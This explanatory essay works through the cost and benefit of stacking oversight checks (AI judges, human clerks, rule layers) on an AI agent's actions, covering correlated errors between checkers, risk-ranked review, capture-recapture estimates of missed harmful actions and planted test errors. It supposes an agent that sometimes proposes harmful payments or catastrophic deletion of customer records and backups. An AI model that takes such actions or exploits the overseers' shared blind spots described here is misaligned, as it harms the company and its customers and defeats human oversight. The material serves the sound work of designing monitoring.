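A check by a clerk might cost $3 an action. At $30 an hour, that pays for six minutes, about as long as a second nurse's check took in the Sydney hospital. Checking every action would cost $300,000 a month, which is more than the company is losing, so it fails the test even if the clerks never miss anything.

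The next table shows how many harmful actions get through as the company adds checks, including a third AI check, and how much the last one saves. The correlation between pairs of checks doesn't determine how much a third check adds, so the figures for a correlation of 0.5 also assume that the difficulty of cases follows a beta distribution.

| AI checks | Get through, unrelated errors | Saved by the last check | Get through, correlation 0.5 | Saved by the last check |
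|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $180,000 | 5.5 | $90,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $18,000 | 3.9 | $33,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | $1,800 | 3.0 | $17,000 |

At $50,000 a check, the company should stop at two, whether or not the checks' errors overlap. If they do overlap, 5.5 harmful actions a month still get through, costing $110,000. A third check of the same kind would prevent too little of that loss to cover its cost, but one that caught half of those actions would save $55,000.

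Statisticians have studied the same choice in proofreading. *hazards of optimal proofreading* discusses a 1982 model for choosing the number of readings that minimises the combined cost of the readings and the errors left in the text. The model assumes that every reading has the same chance of catching each error, as in the "unrelated errors" columns of the table. This assumption probably overstates how well later readings find the remaining errors.

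### Useful and wasteful duplication

Military planners have had this argument too. Donald Rumsfeld, as US defence secretary, said that people doing redundant tasks contributed nothing to defence, while the military historian Frederick Kagan called redundancy a virtue in war. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, reply that neither is right in general. Suppose a task is worth V, a unit costs C, and each unit succeeds with probability p. If the units fail independently and only one has to succeed, a second unit is worth fielding when

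(1 − p)·p·V > C.

In the example, p is 0.9 and V is $20,000, so the left side is $1,800 per harmful action. The new check costs $500 per harmful action because it examines 1,000 actions for every harmful one.

A second copy of a check catches an additional p(1 − p) of all harmful actions, which is largest when p is one half. If the original catches 50% of harmful actions, the copy catches another 25% of the total. The copy adds 9% if the original catches 10%, and about 1% if the original catches 99%. Duplicating a check is therefore least useful when the check is very good or very bad.

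Blanken and Lepore also consider a second unit that succeeds whenever the first one fails, which is possible only if each unit succeeds at least half the time. The condition then becomes (1 − p)·V > C. In the example, such a check would save $200,000, only $20,000 more than one with unrelated errors, whereas reducing the correlation from 0.5 to zero saves $90,000. The company therefore has little reason to search for an overseer with exactly opposite weaknesses when one with mostly different weaknesses would be enough.

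They distinguish redundancy from *expanded capacity*, in which identical units do the same job and the organisation uses all their output. A company that hires another clerk to share a queue of payments expands its capacity. The payments move faster, but each one still gets a single check.

Some duplication benefits the people who supply it. Blanken and Lepore describe military services that expand their budgets, and contractors and politicians who keep unwanted programmes going. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and a general said they were about as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet. A vendor of AI judges also benefits when a company buys a third one.

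### Checking the riskiest tenth

Clerks are too expensive to check every action, but having them check only the riskiest can be worth the cost. Suppose the company can rank actions by risk, and the riskiest tenth contains 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Checking that tenth costs $30,000. If the clerks miss 10% of the harmful actions they check and their errors are unrelated to those of the existing check, this saves $144,000. With a correlation of 0.5, it saves $72,000, still more than twice the cost. The work would take about six full-time clerks, compared with more than sixty for all 100,000 actions.

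The same split also changes the verdict on the AI check.

| Actions the new AI check examines | Cost | Saved, unrelated errors | Saved, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest tenth | $5,000 | $144,000 | $72,000 |
| Other nine tenths | $45,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| All | $50,000 | $180,000 | $90,000 |

Checking every action passes the test overall, but only because the savings on the riskiest tenth outweigh the loss on the rest. On the other nine tenths, the company pays $45,000 to save at most $36,000. The company should apply the formula to each risk group separately.

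These figures assume that the riskiest tenth contains 80% of the harmful actions that the existing check *misses*, which may not be true. If the ranking relies on the same signs as the existing check, a harmful action that gets past the check will also rank as low-risk. But the ranking doesn't have to be very good. If ten harmful actions get through, a randomly chosen tenth of all actions would contain one of them on average, and clerks would save $18,000 at a cost of $30,000. If the chosen tenth contains two, they save $36,000 and the check pays for itself. To find those cases, the ranking could use facts that a convincing explanation doesn't change, such as the size of a payment, a recent change of bank account, or whether anyone can reverse the action.

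The clerks would probably miss more than the assumed 10% of harmful actions. The existing check leaves only about 8 harmful actions in the riskiest tenth, so each clerk would see roughly one a month, and people pay less attention when problems are that rare. But the clerks need to catch only 19% of the harmful actions that reach them to cover their cost.

### False alarms and delay

Suppose the new AI check, applied to every action, blocks 1% of the good actions that would otherwise have gone ahead, or about 1,000 a month. If each false alarm takes $20 of staff time to resolve, the total is $20,000 a month. Suppose also that waiting for the check costs the business 10 cents an action, or another $10,000 a month.

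The full monthly cost is now $80,000. The check still passes easily if its errors are unrelated to those of the existing check, but with a correlation of 0.5 the margin shrinks from $40,000 to $10,000. If it blocked 2% of good actions instead of 1%, it would fail. At 1%, staff would already have to handle more than 200 false alarms for every extra harmful action the check caught, and they might start to approve blocked actions out of habit. The check would then save less than calculated.

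Delay can be the main drawback of extra checks when people have to find time for each other. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied 88 inspections of new software at the telecoms manufacturer Lucent over 18 months. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team. They also varied whether one or two teams inspected the code and, when there were two, whether the programmer had to repair the defects found by the first team before the second inspection. None of this significantly changed how well the inspections detected defects, but some combinations greatly increased the time from finished code to repaired code.

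The lack of a significant difference in detection is weak evidence that extra reviewers add nothing. The 88 inspections were spread over several arrangements, and the researchers had to use defects found per thousand lines, which they call an inaccurate measure of the share of defects found. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives a more favourable summary of an experiment by Porter's group with the same team sizes, saying that two inspectors did significantly better than one and four did little better than two.

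### Losses that are catastrophic and rare

The formula works well for ordinary losses, because the company can count them. Suppose that once in 10 million actions, the agent also proposes something that would cost $100 million, such as deleting all customer records and their backups. The company can then expect one such proposal about every eight years. A second check with unrelated errors and a 10% miss rate would prevent an average of $90,000 in these losses a month, on top of the $180,000 from ordinary harm. The total of $270,000 is still less than the $300,000 it would cost to have clerks check everything.

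But the company can't tell from its own records whether that rate is right. Three years without a single such proposal are also statistically compatible with a rate as high as one in 1.2 million. At that rate, the same check would prevent $750,000 a month in catastrophic losses, and checking everything would cost much less than it saved. Blanken and Lepore quote a defence analyst who compares such decisions to buying insurance and says there is no rigorous, objective way to judge how much is enough.

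Average losses can also understate how much a check is worth. If losing $100 million would bankrupt the company, it may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that risk, as people do when they insure a house.

The company can usually avoid much of this uncertainty because few actions could cause a catastrophe. If only 200 actions a month could delete customer records, a clerk could spend an hour checking each one for a total of $6,000 a month. If the overseers' errors were unrelated, that would be worth doing even if the catastrophe were ten times rarer than one in 10 million actions. The company could also remove the agent's permission to delete backups, which would protect against mistakes that every overseer would miss.

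An error correlation measured on everyday fraud may not apply to catastrophic actions. A catastrophic action might be so unusual that no overseer recognises it, or so blatant that they all do.

### Measuring the overlap before paying for it

The company can measure what a second check adds by having both checkers examine the same sample of actions without seeing each other's verdicts. Because harmful actions are rare, it should draw the sample from the riskiest tenth of actions, where 1 in 125 is harmful. A sample of 6,250 would contain about 50 harmful actions and cost $18,750 in clerks' time.

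Suppose the existing AI check finds 40 harmful actions, the clerks find 30, and 24 are on both lists. The clerks have then found six that the AI check missed. At $20,000 each, catching those six is worth $120,000, more than six times what the clerks cost. Because six is a small count, the average number that only the clerks would find, over many samples of this size, could plausibly be anywhere from about two to thirteen, but even two would cover their cost. The company can reach this conclusion without knowing how many harmful actions the sample contained.

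It needs that total to decide whether to look for a third overseer. The overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of the total, as in the example of inside and outside teams testing the same monitors. The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use it to estimate animal populations from the number of marked animals they catch again.

The mathematician George Pólya applied the same reasoning to misprints. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, supposes that a text has M misprints and that two proofreaders notice each one with probabilities p and q. If they work independently, they should find about Mp and Mq misprints, with Mpq on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves M. For the trial,

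M ≈ 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the two checkers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 of the estimated 50 harmful actions, so about 4 remain unseen. The estimate also implies that the AI check misses 20% and the clerks miss 40%. Both rates are well above the 10% the company had assumed, so it should redo its calculations.

El-Emam and Laitenberger give a formula that directly estimates how many errors both checkers missed. It multiplies the number that only one checker found by the number that only the other found, then divides by the number both found. Here, the estimate is 16 × 6 / 24 = 4.

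### Why four is probably too low

Pólya calls independence an essential assumption, but it is in doubt here, and the three counts cannot reveal a blind spot that both checkers share. Suppose the sample also contained 20 payments supported by forged letters that neither checker could recognise. The checkers would still have found 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50. But there would be 70 harmful actions, and 24 of them would be unseen, six times the estimated 4.

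Cases that are merely hard for both checkers also make the estimate too low. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested several versions of the method on eight documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, which included requirements for a cash machine (29 defects) and a parking garage (27 defects). The estimates were usually too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, the best one was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, versions that allow for some defects being harder to find were typically off by 5% to 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults,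 and they propose a correction based on experience.

When checkers have different strengths, the formula can instead overestimate the number of unseen errors. If clerks mostly find forged letters and a rule layer mostly finds duplicate invoices, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Porter and colleagues abandoned capture–recapture partly because their inspectors often found no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version, which still gives an answer in such cases. In their simulations of two-inspector reviews, using it to decide when to inspect again worked better than never inspecting again.

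If the company plants errors, it doesn't have to assume the checks are independent, because it knows how many errors there are. Suppose it plants 100 harmful actions, set up so that they can't take effect. The AI check misses 20 and the clerks miss 40. If their errors were unrelated, about 8 would get past both. If 12 get past both instead, the error correlation is about 0.2.

This result can also correct the estimate for the real cases. Of the planted errors, both checkers caught 52, only the AI check caught 28, only the clerks caught 8, and neither caught 12. The odds ratio is

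(52 × 12) / (28 × 8) ≈ 2.8.

Capture–recapture assumes a ratio of 1. If real errors have the same ratio as planted ones, the company should multiply the estimate of 4 unseen errors by 2.8, which gives about 11.

One hundred planted errors may be too few to show whether two accurate checkers tend to miss the same ones. If each checker misses 10%, both should miss about 1 of the 100 when their misses are unrelated and 5 or 6 when the correlation is 0.5, and chance can hide that difference. With 300 planted errors, the expected numbers are 3 and about 17.

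Briand and colleagues trace the use of planted errors in software testing to Harlan Mills in 1972, and cite a later objection that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. Easy planted errors make both checkers look better than they are and can hide their shared blind spots. The company should therefore base some planted errors on real frauds that went undetected for months, and have people who didn't design the checks invent others.

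Running two checkers for a while can help even if the company later keeps only one. Blanken and Lepore point out that a manager who can't judge an agency's work directly can set up a second agency and compare results. When the US Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, the Los Alamos laboratory said it couldn't be done. The rival Livermore laboratory promised one in five years, and the missile had its operational test in 1962.

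### Other ways to spend the same money

The next table compares five ways to spend up to $50,000 a month in the original example, where the existing check misses 10%. It leaves out false alarms and delay.

| What the company pays for | Saved, unrelated errors | Saved, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI check on every action, missing 10% | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| A check of another kind on every action, missing 30% | $140,000 | $2,500 |
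| A better AI model for the existing check, missing 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Clerks for the riskiest tenth, missing 10% ($30,000) | $144,000 | $72,000 |
| Clerks for a random sixth, missing 10% | $30,000 | $15,000 |

The saving from a better model doesn't depend on how correlated the checkers' errors are, because there is only one checker. The better model would need a miss rate of 5.5% to match adding a second AI check whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, or 1% if the errors were unrelated. So the more the errors of two AI checks overlap, the stronger the case for paying for one better check instead.

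A different kind of check can be worth buying even if it is much less accurate. With a miss rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.1, it would save $112,500, more than the second AI check saves with a correlation of 0.5. A rule layer complemented an AI judge on dangerous commands in a similar way. But a weaker check adds almost nothing if its errors overlap heavily with those of the existing check. The company should measure that overlap before it spends much on building a new check, since a different method usually costs more to set up than another copy of an old one.

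Random checks are a poor way to stop harm, because most of them fall on good actions. Their main use is to test the ranking. According to the company's figures, the nine tenths of actions ranked safest contain 20 harmful ones among 90,000. A random audit of 2,000 of those 90,000 would cost $6,000 and would most likely find no harmful actions. If it found four, the ranking would probably be missing far more harmful actions than the company thought, perhaps because fraudsters had started to split large payments into small ones.

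The value of each option depends on what the company has already bought. If it starts with clerks checking the riskiest tenth of actions, and their errors are unrelated to those of the existing check, only 2.8 harmful actions a month get through. A second AI check on everything that caught 45% of those would save about $25,000, so it would not be worth its $50,000 cost, though it would have looked worthwhile if the company had bought it first. It makes sense to start with the option that saves the most for its cost, then recalculate before buying another.

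### When AI checks cost almost nothing

These answers will change quickly, because AI checks are getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

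The cost of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance. Benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what a company pays for a judge that reads long records of an agent's work.

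If prices fall 13-fold a year, the $0.50 check will cost about 4 cents after a year. If they fall 4.7-fold, it will cost about 11 cents. Either price would justify using the AI check on the safer nine tenths of actions, even with a correlation of 0.5 between errors. At 4 cents, the company could also afford more AI checks. If their errors are unrelated, it should stop at three, when one harmful action gets through every ten months. With a correlation of 0.5, under the same assumptions as before, each additional check pays for itself up to the eighth, but 1.6 harmful actions still get through every month.

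The company should use fewer checks if they raise false alarms. If each extra check blocked another 0.2% of good actions, and each false alarm cost $20, the company should stop at five checks. Cheaper models don't reduce that cost if a person has to resolve every false alarm. They also don't remove errors that the models share, which is why nine AI judges in Kohli's main test were worth only about two independent votes.

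If clerks' wages stay the same, a human check that now costs six times as much as an AI check will cost nearly eighty times as much in a year. The clerks will also have more to check. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing capacity available to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If this company's agent took on work at the same rate, the clerks who now check one in ten of its actions could check about one in fifty.

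Choosing which actions the clerks see would then matter more than adding another AI vote. A cheap AI model could rank the actions, provided it uses different evidence or a different method from the existing check. Otherwise it will tend to rate as safe the same actions that the existing check wrongly passed, and the clerks won't see them.
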